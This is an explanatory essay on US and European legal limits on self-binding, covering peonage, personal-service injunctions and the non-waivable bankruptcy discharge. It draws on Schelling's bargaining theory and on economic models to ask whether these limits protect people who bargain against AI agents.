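# Legal limits on self-binding as protection against stronger AI bargainers

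## Which laws stop people from binding themselves completely?

Someone who signs a lease, a loan or a one-year employment contract gives up some freedom to change course later, and gets something in exchange because the other side can plan around the promise. Legal systems limit how far people can bind themselves this way. In the United States, most of the limits come from three rules: the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude, the refusal of courts to order anyone to perform personal services, and a release from debt in bankruptcy that nobody can sign away beforehand. Lawmakers and judges made these rules with human employers and lenders in mind. It is a further question how well the rules protect people when the other party is an AI system, which may bargain better than a person and may keep its promises, or carry out its threats, more reliably.

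Suppose a woman agrees to work for ten years at a firm that AI agents run day to day, in exchange for $450,000 now. Her contract lets the firm fetch her back and make her work if she leaves. She has a lawyer, has thought about the deal for months, and prefers it to any other open to her. If she quits after a year, the firm can sue her for its loss, but no American court will order her back to work, and anyone who forces her back to work off the money commits a federal crime. If she has spent it all, a bankruptcy court will probably release her from the debt too, unless the firm can show that she took the money by fraud.

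She is attempting self-binding, which means acting now so that she cannot later choose otherwise, or can do so only at a heavy loss. An anti-self-binding protection is a legal rule that forbids a form of self-binding, or refuses to enforce it even with full consent. Her contract is also a commitment, meaning a course of action that she fixes in advance and that others can see. Promises, threats and final offers are all commitments. A commitment is credible to the extent that others have reason to expect the person to keep it. Hers has little credibility because everyone involved knows that she can leave.

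An example with invented numbers shows what she loses as a result. Suppose she could earn $40,000 a year elsewhere. Leaving interest aside, her outside option, which is what she gets if she walks away, is $400,000 over ten years. If her work over the same period is worth $500,000 to the firm, the surplus, or total gain from the deal compared with no deal, is $100,000, and a price of $450,000 would split it evenly. Now suppose the firm has learned that half the people who make such offers leave after five years with nothing left to repay. The average signer is then worth $375,000, and the firm will not pay more than that in advance. A woman who fully intends to stay needs at least $400,000, so she gets no offer worth taking, although she is exactly the worker the firm wants. The firm can still hire her by the month, but she cannot get the lump sum.

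### Servitude and peonage

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1865, abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as a punishment for crime. In 1867 Congress largely ruled out an exception for people who agreed to servitude by passing the Anti-Peonage Act, which banned peonage, or compulsory labour to pay off a debt. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Act voided every state law that enforced such labour, "voluntary or involuntary", and made it a crime to hold a person in peonage or return a person to it.

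In the leading case, *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), a Black labourer named Bailey received a $15 advance and agreed in December 1907 to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company would keep back $1.25 a month until he had repaid the advance. He worked through January and a few days of February, then quit without repaying. Alabama law let a jury treat those facts as sufficient evidence that he had meant to cheat his employer from the start, and a local rule of evidence barred him from testifying about intentions he had not voiced at the time. The jury convicted him, and he faced a $30 fine plus costs, or 136 days of hard labour if he could not pay.

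The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, judged the statute by its natural effect rather than its fraud label, and found that it made people serve out their debts under threat of prison. Bailey's consent did not make the statute valid. Compelled service, Hughes wrote, is "not less involuntary because of the original agreement", and breaking the contract exposed Bailey to a claim for the employer's loss "but not to enforced labor". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, making the best short case for letting workers make firmer promises. He reasoned that the state should prohibit a labour contract that ought not to exist but may back performance of a fair and proper one with a penalty, which is no worse for being effective. Hughes's reply was that the statute's most likely victims were the poor and the ignorant.

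The ban still lets people work to pay off a debt so long as they can stop, and it lets an employer sue a worker who stops. A state may also punish someone who takes an advance if it proves they planned to abscond when they took it. In *Pollock*, the justices also accepted prison labour and a few civic duties, such as work on highways, as compatible with a system of free labour. The case involved a Florida labourer who had pleaded guilty over a $5 advance, and the justices struck down the whole statute. Their ruling came 33 years after *Bailey*, which had no immediate effect on peonage laws in other southern states, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama*.

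The European Convention on Human Rights differs slightly. It bans slavery and servitude with no exception for convicts, and exempts ordinary prison work only from its separate ban on forced labour.

### Orders to perform personal services

When someone breaks a contract, a court can usually either award damages, which is money for the loss, or order specific performance, which means ordering the person to do what they promised. Judges routinely order specific performance of a promise to sell land, but not of a promise to work.

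In *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Wolf* (1981), Chief Judge Cooke of New York's highest court wrote that courts originally refused to order people to perform personal service contracts because they did not want to supervise performances that depend on personal effort. In an early New York case about an opera singer, the judge doubted that any officer of the court knew Italian opera well enough to tell whether the defendant was singing in the spirit of the contract. After the Civil War, the Thirteenth Amendment gave courts a stronger reason to refuse, though how strong is unsettled. *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* (Krawiec and Oman, 2025) points out that American courts have never seriously questioned the rule, so the Supreme Court has never had to decide whether the Constitution requires it.

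Krawiec and Oman think the rule protects the wrong people. Most American employees, including nearly all the low-paid ones, work "at will" and can quit at any time without breaking a contract. The people who promise a fixed term tend to be chief executives, athletes and entertainers, who have lawyers and plenty of bargaining power. This is a fair description of today's labour market, but it is a weaker argument for change than it looks, because a firm that could enforce ten-year terms might start asking much lower-paid workers for them. Krawiec and Oman themselves observe that employers who cannot get an enforceable promise to stay look for substitutes, such as the non-compete agreements that some fast-food workers sign.

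The partial exception comes from an English case, *Lumley v Wagner* (1852). Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing for Benjamin Lumley at Her Majesty's Theatre in London two nights a week for three months, and nowhere else. The manager of Covent Garden then offered her more money. The Lord Chancellor, Lord St Leonards, conceded that he could not make her sing for Lumley. But he could forbid her to sing for anyone else, and he openly hoped the order would persuade her to keep her contract. Lawyers call this a negative injunction, and it can put strong pressure on a performer. In 1936 an English judge granted one against Bette Davis, who had left Hollywood to make films in Britain, and she went back to finish her contract with Warner Bros.

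Courts have kept the exception narrow because a broad one would defeat the rule. In *Whitwood Chemical Co v Hardman* (1891), an employer sought such an order against a manager on a ten-year contract. Lord Justice Lindley said that under it the man "must either be idle, or specifically perform the agreement". The woman with the $450,000 offer would be in the same position. Under New York's test, as Cooke set it out, an employer must show that the services are unique, that the employee agreed expressly or by clear implication not to work elsewhere during the term, and that the employer would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Once the term is over, the employer must show much more. The sportscaster Warner Wolf signed with CBS while he still had a duty to negotiate in good faith with ABC. The court agreed that he had broken his contract but refused to take him off the air, and left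 ABC free to seek damages.

Even so, the rule changes how people bargain. *The Argument for Self-Help Specific Performance*, an article on sports contracts, describes how little a club can do when a player under a valid contract refuses to play in order to get better terms.

German law reaches nearly the same result in a different way. A German court may order an employee to do the promised work, but the code of civil procedure bars the fines and detention that would normally enforce such an order.

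### The discharge in bankruptcy

A discharge releases a bankrupt person from debts, so creditors can no longer collect those debts from later earnings. In chapter 7, the simplest American procedure, the debtor gives up whatever property the law does not exempt, the creditors share it, and the court cancels most of the remaining debt. Some debts survive, including child support, many taxes and most student loans. The court can refuse the discharge to a debtor who hid property or lied under oath.

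A legal protection is non-waivable if an agreement to give it up (a waiver) has no effect. The bankruptcy discharge is non-waivable in advance. Bartell (2022), in *Waiver of Discharge*, explains that courts will not enforce a promise never to file for bankruptcy, or a clause in which the borrower renounces the discharge before filing. Once a chapter 7 case is under way, the debtor can give up the discharge, but only in a signed document that the court approves. Before 1978, the debtor only had to file the document. Bartell doubts that even waivers made during a case are ever truly voluntary. In the cases she examined, debtors typically signed to settle an actual or threatened lawsuit that they often had no means to fight.

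Title 11 of the U.S. Code provides a second route for single debts, called reaffirmation. A debtor who wants to keep paying a car lender, for example, can make a new binding agreement before the discharge. The lender must make set disclosures, and the agreement must be filed with the court. The debtor's lawyer must certify that the agreement is informed, voluntary and free of undue hardship. If the debtor has no lawyer, the judge must instead find, for most debts, that the agreement serves the debtor's interest. The debtor can still cancel until the discharge or sixty days after the filing, whichever is later. Debtors may also repay a discharged debt voluntarily, but creditors cannot compel them to, and a debtor's carelessness does not revive the claim. Bankruptcy Judge Klein held that a debtor could rely on his discharge even though he had failed to mention it when an old creditor obtained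 a new judgment against him.

In *Local Loan Co. v. Hunt* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy can free a person's future wages from an earlier pledge to a lender. Hunt had borrowed $300 in 1930 and pledged part of his future wages as security. He went bankrupt, and a court discharged his debts in October 1932. Eight days later the lender sued his employer for a share of the wages he had earned since filing. Illinois courts treated such a pledge as a property right that outlived bankruptcy, but Justice George Sutherland rejected that view. He wrote that the power to earn a living is a personal liberty at least as much as it is property, and that for a wage earner there is little difference between earning nothing and "earning wholly for a creditor". The same principle would have applied if Hunt had pledged all his future wages.

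Germany also cancels personal debts, but makes people wait longer than the United States does. For three years before the release, debtors normally assign to a trustee the part of their income that creditors could seize. An American who files under chapter 7 keeps what she earns after filing.

A narrower American rule protects borrowers before bankruptcy. In a confession of judgment, a borrower agrees in advance that the lender may obtain a court judgment without notice or a hearing. Since 1985, a Federal Trade Commission rule has forbidden the lenders and retailers it covers to put such clauses in consumer credit contracts. Business borrowers can still agree to them in some states.

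### Three strengths of binding

A person can put three different things behind a promise, and the law treats them very differently.

The weakest is liability for damages. The woman in the example can give the firm a valid claim against her, but the claim is worth only what she owns or will earn. Creditors with a judgment can take part of her wages, usually no more than a quarter of take-home pay under federal law, and only until a bankruptcy discharge ends the debt.

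She can make a firmer promise by pledging assets. If she mortgages a house to the firm, the mortgage survives her bankruptcy because, as *The Discharge* explains, the court cancels only her personal liability and leaves earlier liens in place. A brother who guarantees the debt also stays liable. She could also leave the $450,000 with a third party who pays it out year by year as she works. This would give the firm nearly everything it wants, but she would gain almost nothing over a salary.

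The strongest backing a person could offer for a promise is her body or her lifelong income, and the law doesn't allow either. No one may force her to work, a court won't order her to, and a pledge of her future wages can't outlast a bankruptcy discharge. People who own property can still make large credible promises, up to about $450,000 for someone with a house worth that much. The limits fall most heavily on people whose only asset is their capacity to work, since they have nothing else to back such a promise. The main disagreement is whether the limits burden these people or protect them.

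### Why the law draws the line there

The oldest reason for limiting self-binding is to protect liberty. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people who sell themselves into slavery give up what justifies leaving them to their own choices, and that freedom cannot include being "free not to be free". Mill saw that this argument extends beyond slavery, since every long contract gives up some later freedom, and ordinary life requires such contracts. The argument therefore explains the ban on servitude better than it explains why a well-advised opera singer cannot agree to let a court order three months of singing.

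Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave a broader account in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). They call an entitlement inalienable when the law forbids its transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. They gave two main kinds of reason for such a rule: it may prevent harm to outsiders, or it may protect people from their own choices, sometimes in a way they would themselves have chosen in a calmer moment. The American judges used both. Sutherland called it a matter of public concern when wage earners end up as paupers. Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote *Pollock*, argued that forced labour lowers pay and worsens conditions for every worker who competes with it.

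Jackson's other reason bears most directly on bargaining. He wrote that a worker's defence against bad pay or bad treatment is "the right to change employers". Without that right, the worker has no outside option, so the employer has no reason to behave well. On this view, the protection prevents a bad bargain at signing and also preserves the worker's bargaining power afterwards, by making her promise to stay less credible than she might like.

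### When the other side is an AI

No AI system that bargains today owns assets or is a party to the contract. It acts as a delegate for a firm or a person. The woman's contract would therefore be with the firm, and she could sue the firm if it failed to pay. But the protections apply unevenly to her and the firm. A company cannot be physically held and has no working life to pledge, and only individuals can have their debts discharged under chapter 7. A firm can back a promise with everything it owns. It may also be able to set its AI agents to keep to a negotiating policy under pressure, and show the other side that it has done so.

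The credibility gap is the difference between how firmly people can commit and how firmly AI agents may be able to. The rules on servitude, personal services and discharge widen it. One view is that this is a loss, because people will miss deals, like the $450,000 one, that a more trustworthy partner could have had. The opposing view starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that being unable to commit can be an advantage in bargaining. A skilled and patient negotiator can talk a person into almost any promise, but gains little if no court will enforce it.

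## How can being unable to make a promise protect someone?

A bank manager who can open the vault at any hour is worth threatening. If the vault has a time lock that nobody can override, a robber who comes at midnight gains nothing by pointing a gun at her, and one who knows about the lock will probably stay away. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, listed the time lock with several similar devices. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and the locks. At Yale, instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, so an angry student had nothing to demand from them. Such devices protect people only while they are in force. Robbers can still hold the manager until opening time, and a student can still threaten an instructor before the grades go in.

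In these cases the victim cannot do what the threatener wants, but Schelling added in a footnote that being unable to make an enforceable promise may also protect a person from extortion. His example was the mandatory secret ballot. Because a voter cannot prove how she voted, her promise to vote a certain way is worth little to someone who wants to buy her vote, and so is a threat to punish her for voting the other way. The rule is a nuisance to a voter who would like to sell her vote, but it protects one who fears coercion. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) wrote that the voter is "stripped of his power to be intimidated", though how well secret ballots have worked in practice is a separate matter.

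A small game near the end of the essay shows how the power to make a binding promise can be a disadvantage. Two players, whom Schelling called North and East, have two decisions to settle. Suppose that in the first, East can hurt North, with some harm to himself, and in the second, North has something East wants. If North cannot bind himself, East's threat is useless, because North could promise to give way later but would have no reason to do so once the danger had passed. If North can bind himself, East can demand a binding promise at the start. A worker's future wages are like North's later decision. Someone can threaten her today, but her wages will arrive over many years, so he may need an enforceable promise to get them.

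### The advantages of being able to bind oneself

Most of the essay makes the opposite point. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and his main example is a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would walk away. If the seller has seen the bet and would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it for $16,000.

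Schelling then imagined a society with a cult whose members can never go back on the words "cross my heart". When a member says "$16,000, cross my heart", the offer is final. When a non-member says "$19,000", everyone knows he is only haggling, so members have the advantage. If both sides are members, each has a reason to speak first, which creates a danger of its own. If the credibility gap is real, AI agents are like the cult's members and most people are like the outsiders.

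The power to promise also makes trades possible. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Schelling described this right as the power to accept a commitment, because few lenders would deal with a company that nobody could sue. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both want the prisoner to make a binding promise of silence, but he has no way to make one. A contractor with no assets has a milder version of this problem in a country that does not jail debtors. If he cannot pay damages, customers may refuse to hire him or offer him worse terms. The woman with the $450,000 offer is in much the same position as the contractor.

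The rules on servitude, personal services and discharge mainly stop people from making certain promises, which Schelling distinguished from final offers and threats. The other party to a bargain can release someone from a promise, but a final offer or a threat works only if the other party cannot release the person who made it. The rules hardly affect the house buyer's bet, which backs a final offer, as long as he has $5,000 to lose. They therefore deprive the person they protect of loans and long contracts, but weaken her much less in haggling over a price. An AI agent may well out-haggle her anyway, and repealing the rules would do little to help.

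### Three channels of protection

Being unable to make a promise can protect a person from extortion because she has nothing an extorter can get. Threats usually take effort or money to prepare, and someone who expects no return has no reason to make one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling remarked that a person could in principle escape extortion by having her assets legally impounded or by breaking the hand she uses to sign cheques. A visible ability to keep promises can instead invite extortion. Schelling described a New York suburb where some motorists carried club cards that identified them to the police as people who would pay a bribe and keep quiet about it. The card helped a driver because he showed it only after being stopped. If officers could have recognised members on the road, they could have concentrated on stopping them.

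When a threat comes anyway, the limits on promising may still cap the loss, since a bankruptcy discharge stops creditors from taking later earnings. The cap also helps when there is no threat. If an AI sales agent talks a man into a ruinous loan, he may lose his savings and his credit, but bankruptcy usually lets him start again.

The right to leave protects people while the deal is running by keeping their outside option available. Suppose the woman in the earlier example takes the job at $45,000 a year instead of a lump sum, and could still earn $40,000 elsewhere. The firm can add unpaid hours or unpleasant duties, but she will leave if they make the job worse for her by more than $5,000 a year. If a court would order her back to work, the firm could go much further, which is the danger Justice Jackson had in mind in *Pollock*.

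In *Pollock*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a federal report on Maine lumber camps. Employment agents recruited men in Boston, often telling them that the camps were a few miles from a town, but some then had to walk 60 or 70 miles into the forest. Recruits left "by the score". In 1907 the lumber companies obtained a state law that made it a crime to take an advance and then, with intent to defraud, fail to work it off. Local judges convicted men with little regard to intent, and foremen used the threat of jail to keep others at work. The recruits learned what they had agreed to only when they arrived. Limits on what they could promise at the outset would not have given them that information, but a right to leave would have let them act on it.

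### An example with a threat and a loan

An invented example, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, shows how this protection can work. A blackmailer can do a woman 100 of harm by leaking her private records, and making the threat would cost him 40. She has 30 in savings and will earn far more than 100 over her working life. If the law lets her pledge her future earnings, he can demand 100, since paying that much is no worse for her than suffering the harm. He would gain 60, so he makes the threat. If the law does not let her pledge them, he can get at most her 30. He would lose 10, so he does not make the threat.

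The rule has a cost as well. Suppose that the same woman would gain 30 from a loan, perhaps to train for a better job, and that no lender will make it without the same pledge. Let *p* be the chance that she faces such a threatener and *q* the chance that she wants such a loan. Without the rule, she can expect to lose 100*p* to threats and gain 30*q* from borrowing. With the rule, she does neither. The protection therefore pays when

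100*p* > 30*q*,

or in other words when *p* is more than three-tenths of *q*. If she has an even chance of wanting the loan, her chance of facing the threatener has to be above 15%.

That condition is hard to satisfy, because far more people want loans than meet extortionists. It is easier to satisfy when the threatened harm is greater: if the harm is 1,000 and the victim's future earnings can cover it, *p* only has to be above 1.5%. Nobody can read *p* off today's crime figures, because the rule itself may be keeping threats rare. *p* is the chance that a person meets someone who would threaten her if she could pledge her earnings. AI agents may raise it by making victims easier to find and approach, but nobody knows by how much.

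The example assumes that the threatener knows what she has, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, carries out the threat if she refuses, gains nothing from the harm itself, and cannot come back later. Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, discusses a mugger who finds that his victim has no cash and makes her promise to post him some the next day. Chwang has to suppose that this mugger is about to leave the country for good, because otherwise he would not need a promise and could threaten her again once she had been to the bank.

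The argument also assumes that courts would enforce a pledge she made under threat, which they normally would not. Under the standard rule of American contract law, quoted in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2003), a victim can cancel a contract if the other party's improper threat left her no reasonable alternative. A ban on pledging earnings adds protection when she cannot prove the threat or when the law does not count it as improper. It also stops her from pledging her earnings to a bank that knows nothing of the threat. Without the ban, she could borrow from the bank and hand the threatener the cash, and this rule would not let her cancel the loan because the bank had not threatened her.

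Changing the cost of the threat from 40 to 20 gives a different result:

| | Threatener can take | His net gain if the threat costs 40 | His net gain if the threat costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can pledge future earnings | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| She cannot pledge them | 30 | −10, so he makes no threat | 10 |

At the lower cost, he threatens her even though she can pledge nothing, and she loses her 30. The rule still saves her 70 by capping the loss. It now leaves her better off on average when 70*p* > 30*q*, so with an even chance of wanting the loan, *p* has to be above about 21%. Cheaper threats make the rule less valuable in each encounter, although they may make encounters more common. Schelling hastily calculated that a high-school graduate of his day who could produce $3,000 or $4,000 of value a year could destroy a hundred times as much. He thought it fortunate that extortionists usually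 have to identify themselves and deliver their demands openly. Software that can make demands without revealing who runs it would weaken that safeguard.

### When the other side is not bluffing

The threatener in the example would do the harm only if he had first set out to be paid. Other people would rather carry out their threats than go unpaid. In such cases, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue in *Credible Coercion* (2004), courts hurt the victim by refusing to enforce her promise. They say the refusal helps her only if the threat was not credible or if the rule deters people from making threats.

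Their earlier paper models this, and a few invented numbers can illustrate it. A buyer has agreed to pay 60 for a machine worth 100 to her. The seller's costs then rise to 80, so he would lose 20 by delivering it. Breaking the contract would cost him only 10 in damages, so he would rather do that. Any new price between 70 and 90 would leave both of them better off than a breach. If she can bind herself to pay 80, she gets the machine and comes out 20 ahead. If courts will cancel the higher price as coerced, he has no reason to ask for it, so he breaks the contract and she gets only the 10 in damages.

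Whether being unable to make a promise protects someone depends largely on what the other side would do without one. An extortionist who expects no money makes no threat, but the seller still breaks the contract, and the frightened kidnapper may kill his prisoner. An AI agent with better offers elsewhere is probably not bluffing when it threatens to walk away, and a person who cannot promise enough will lose the deal. Schelling's protective argument applies to threats that people prepare in order to be paid, so it does not help someone whose problem is that nobody wants to trade with her.

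Chwang considers a similar objection, that a mugger who can get no guarantee of payment may kill his victim. Chwang replies that the mugger might also walk away. He adds that if courts enforced coerced promises whenever the alternative was bad enough, muggers would have a reason to make worse threats. The second point is persuasive only if muggers know what the courts do and plan accordingly.

Consumer lending offers a real example of threats used mainly to extract payment. American finance companies used to take borrowers' household goods as security for loans. The Federal Trade Commission found that lenders rarely seized the goods, which had little resale value, but used the threat of seizure to make borrowers pay, refinance on costlier terms or give up valid defences. Federal rules now forbid lenders to take this kind of security in consumer loans unless the loan paid for the goods, according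 to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Commission expected the ban and its companion rules to have only a marginal effect on the cost and availability of credit, and judged that borrowers would gain a good deal from no longer facing the threat.

### Conditions for protection

The rule protects someone only if the other side knows about it and believes it. A robber who has never heard of the time lock may shoot the manager for refusing to open the vault. A threatener who wrongly thinks that the woman can pledge her earnings may spend his 40, demand 100, and do the harm when she can offer only 30. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling advised soldiers facing a riot to show no sign that the crowd's threats were reaching them, because the crowd may carry out threats it thinks they have received. An AI agent can look up bankruptcy law in moments, so ignorance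 should be rarer than it is among human threateners. A more worrying case is an agent set to make the same demand of everyone and punish every refusal, without checking who can pay. One person's inability to promise will not deter that agent, but it could still deter whoever chooses the policy if enough targets share it.

The rule also protects someone only if the other side cannot get around it. The woman in the example is safe only if the threatener cannot reach her other property, a brother who would pay for her, or her wages each payday. Schelling pointed out that a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he cannot communicate with the victim's friends and relatives. He even suggested a law that would immediately confine them all, though he admitted it was perhaps impractical. An old English law instead made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates.

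Finally, the other side must not be able to demand a waiver. Schelling stressed that ballot secrecy has to be mandatory, because if it were optional, a threatener would order the voter to give it up. The federal credit rules follow the same reasoning. A lender may not take an assignment of a consumer's future wages unless the consumer can revoke it at will or it is a payroll deduction plan that starts with the loan. The FTC's guide for businesses also lists waivers of exemption among the prohibited terms. In these clauses, borrowers give up the legal protection that keeps some of their property out of creditors' reach. Without such rules, a person could still resolve never to sign a waiver, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that some potential targets announce in advance that they will never give in. But a threatener can press her to break her resolution, whereas she has no power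 to change the law.

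## Why forbid self-binding when each person could refuse it?

Economists object to the protections on the grounds that a rational person can decline an extra option, so it cannot hurt her. If courts enforced ten-year labour contracts, the woman with the $450,000 offer could still turn hers down, and she would sign only if she expected to be better off. Enforcement could therefore only help her, and refusing to enforce the contract takes away a deal that she and the firm both want.

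Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, recalls making this argument to a California judge. An entrepreneur had borrowed $500,000 at 12% a year to open a restaurant, then fallen behind on payments. When the lender sued, the borrower's lawyers argued that the whole contract was void because state law capped the rate at 11%. Basu, an economist, wrote to the judge that the cap was unreasonable, because both adults had expected to gain and there was no reason to think anyone else would lose. Another economist had sent the judge almost the same letter.

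The reasoning applies to any limit on contracts. Aghion and Hermalin (1990), in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency*, describe a common reaction that a limit either has no effect, because nobody wanted to go past it, or stops the parties from doing what they wish. Müller and Schmitz (2020), in *The Right to Quit Work*, connect this reasoning to the Coase theorem, under which two rational parties who can bargain without cost will choose the contract with the largest total surplus. If the theorem holds and no outsider suffers, a ban on waiving the right to quit can only reduce that surplus.

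It is hard to find a principled exception to freedom of contract. In *Global Labor Standards and Local Freedoms*, Basu (2003) writes that John Stuart Mill, worried that poor people might sell themselves into slavery, first proposed in 1848 that the law should not allow very long contracts. Basu finds this too arbitrary, since it could also rule out a 30-year mortgage. He also mentions an 1859 Louisiana law that let people of colour, and no one else, choose a master and become slaves for life. Few people would want that law back, but disgust at it doesn't explain why people should be forbidden to sign a contract they could refuse.

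The objection that each person could refuse assumes that refusing leaves a person in the same position whether or not the law allows the contract. Schelling's extortion argument shows one way this assumption can fail, because being able to pledge future earnings can expose a person to threats that nobody would otherwise make. It can also fail in ordinary markets where nobody makes threats or mistakes.

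### What a refusal reveals

In Aghion and Hermalin's model, an entrepreneur knows how likely her project is to fail, but the investor does not. To show that she expects to succeed, she offers him a large payment if it fails. The offer is persuasive because an entrepreneur with a bad project would be more likely to have to pay. But once entrepreneurs with good projects make such offers, the investor assumes that anyone who doesn't has a bad one. An entrepreneur can still refuse to make the offer, but she will then get worse terms from the investor.

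An invented example shows when a ban would help. Lenders cannot tell good risks, who default one time in ten, from bad risks, who default slightly more than four times in ten. To cover the extra losses, they need a premium of 20 from a bad risk and nothing from a good one. The law allows a harsh bond that costs the borrower 50 if she defaults and is worth nothing to the lender. On average, signing costs a good risk 5 and a bad risk just over 20. Good risks therefore sign, and bad risks pay the premium. If the law bans bonds, lenders charge everyone the average premium instead:

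| Bad risks per 100 borrowers | Premium under a ban | Each good risk gains | Each bad risk gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 450 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 375 |
| 40 | 8 | −3 | 12 | 300 |

The total gain from the ban is the 5 that each good risk no longer spends on proving herself. With 10 bad risks in 100, everyone is better off. With more than 25, the bad risks gain at the good risks' expense, and some good risks may stop borrowing. That would leave a higher share of bad risks and raise the premium for the remaining borrowers.

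If good risks agreed not to sign bonds, the agreement would not last. With nobody signing, each would pay a premium of 2, but one of them could offer a mild bond that costs her 10 if she defaults. On average, the bond would cost her 1 and a bad risk just over 4. Only a good risk would gain by offering it, so a lender could safely drop her premium. Once other good risks copied her, anyone without a bond would face the full premium of 20. Bad risks would then sign mild bonds too, and good risks would need harsher ones to stand out. Aghion and Hermalin argue for the same reason that debtors must not be able to waive their protections, because good risks would waive them to prove themselves and the benefit would be lost.

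Aghion and Hermalin's argument requires that the borrower know more about her own risk than the lender does, and that she have the bargaining power. They find that a ban cannot improve efficiency if the lender has that power and makes the offers. A ban can also do harm when bad projects nearly always fail and good ones rarely fail, because the contract that a borrower with a good project would want anyway is then enough to show that her project is good. They add that borrowers with less to lose may take less care, so the model may overstate the gains from legal limits.

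### Overwork as a penalty

Müller and Schmitz find a case for an unwaivable right to quit even when both sides are rational and know the same things when they sign. In their example, a firm hires someone to develop a vaccine and then produce it. The firm can observe whether the research succeeds, but not how hard he works on it. It can pay a bonus for success, but he has no money to pay a fine for failure. If he can waive his right to quit, the firm can use the contract to punish failure by making him produce more doses than are worth the trouble to him. He accepts because the contract as a whole is no worse than his alternatives. If the research fails, the extra work wastes part of the surplus, and he cannot pay the firm to release him from it.

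If the worker can always quit, the firm has to pay him enough to stay, so it no longer asks for the excess work. But motivating him during the research then costs more, and the firm more often settles for low effort. Total surplus can rise or fall. When the ban raises it, the worker gains and the firm may lose. In an extension of the model, the firm must first invest in equipment, and the ban can make that investment unprofitable. If it does, the deal never happens, and both sides can lose.

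### Effects on other people's terms

Many bonded labourers willingly take an advance from an employer and work to pay it off. Genicot (2001), in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, argues that this may be their best option only because the existence of bonded labour has driven out a better one. The argument responds to evidence that seems to strongly support the objection to a ban. Genicot cites nineteenth-century reports that bonded labourers in India lived better than free labourers of the same caste, and many freed labourers went back to their masters where governments did not strictly enforce a ban.

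Villagers in Genicot's model earn nothing in the lean season and need credit to live on until the harvest. They own nothing a bank could seize, so a bank can punish default only by refusing future loans. A landlord can take repayment directly from the harvest wage. If defaulters can always turn to the landlord, they have less to fear from losing bank credit, so default becomes more tempting and the banks stop lending. The landlord can bring this about just by making bondage attractive enough. Each villager then freely chooses bondage over having no credit at all. In Genicot's numerical example, where the harvest wage is 2, a bonded villager consumes about 0.88 in each season, compared with about 0.95 if bondage were banned and the banks lent.

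This argument assumes that the landlord can commit to his offer. If he cannot, he will give defaulters the worst terms they would accept, so borrowers will still fear default, the banks will keep lending, and the option of bondage will do the villagers no harm. Even then, he may be able to drive out the banks by bribing borrowers at harvest time to default, if he can afford it. The argument also assumes that the banks would lend if bondage were banned. Where harvest wages are too low for that, a ban gains the villagers nothing.

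Borrowers can also worsen one another's terms by competing for lenders. If lenders are scarce, a borrower who can pledge her labour can promise more than one who cannot, and the others have to match her or go without a loan. Once everyone can make the same pledge, much of the benefit may go to the lenders. Von Lilienfeld-Toal and Mookherjee (2010), in *The Political Economy of Debt Bondage*, model how limits on bonded labour reduce lenders' profits and so affect other borrowers. The limits also make it harder for a borrower to promise repayment credibly, and they become more attractive as borrowers grow wealthier or have more kinds of collateral. This complicates the case for the limits as a protection for the poorest. In *Bankruptcy Law, Bonded Labor And Inequality* (2005), the same economists warned that weaker claims on defaulters may shut more poor people out of credit.

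### One contract and many

Basu later defended some exceptions to the principle in his letter. One worker who gives up the right to join a union in return for a better job may harm nobody. But if the law allows all such contracts, many firms may ask for them, and jobs without the condition may deteriorate so much that workers who care about unions end up worse off. Congress outlawed these "yellow-dog" contracts in 1932. On Basu's argument, such a ban protects other workers, since the one who signs has judged the trade worth making.

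His proof has to explain how many contracts together can affect other people when no single contract does. He first assumes infinitely many people, and then assumes that people fail to notice tiny changes. For example, someone may not care whether her coffee has one grain of sugar or two, but still care about a spoonful. In a version with three people, each prefers to sign regardless of what the others do, but all three would rather that nobody signed than that everybody did.

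A simpler version needs neither assumption. Suppose that each of 1,000 workers can gain 10 by signing, and that each signature lowers every other worker's pay by 0.02. If all of them sign, each gains 10 and loses about 20. A worker who refuses while the others sign still loses about 20 and gains nothing, so refusing does not protect her.

Basu claims to have proved only that this can happen. He would let people sign a particular kind of contract unless someone shows that it does happen with contracts of that kind. In *Pollock*, Justice Jackson said that forced labour drags down pay for competing workers. The argument needs evidence of effects like this one, but Jackson asserted it without measuring it.

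### Mistakes and manipulation

A simpler answer to the objection is that people who misjudge contracts can accept offers they should refuse. Aghion and Hermalin generally want courts to enforce contracts as written when neither side has private information, but they concede in a footnote that courts may need to step in when one party is less competent than the other.

Suppose that half the long-term contracts a woman is offered would leave her better off by 20, and the other half would leave her worse off by 60. If she accepts every good one and no bad one, the freedom to sign is worth 10 per offer on average. If she also accepts a third of the bad ones, that freedom is worth nothing. Now suppose a firm learns what persuades her and sends four bad offers for every good one. If she still accepts every good offer, she loses on average once she accepts more than one in twelve of the bad ones,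 so she could end up worse off even if her judgement is as good as before.

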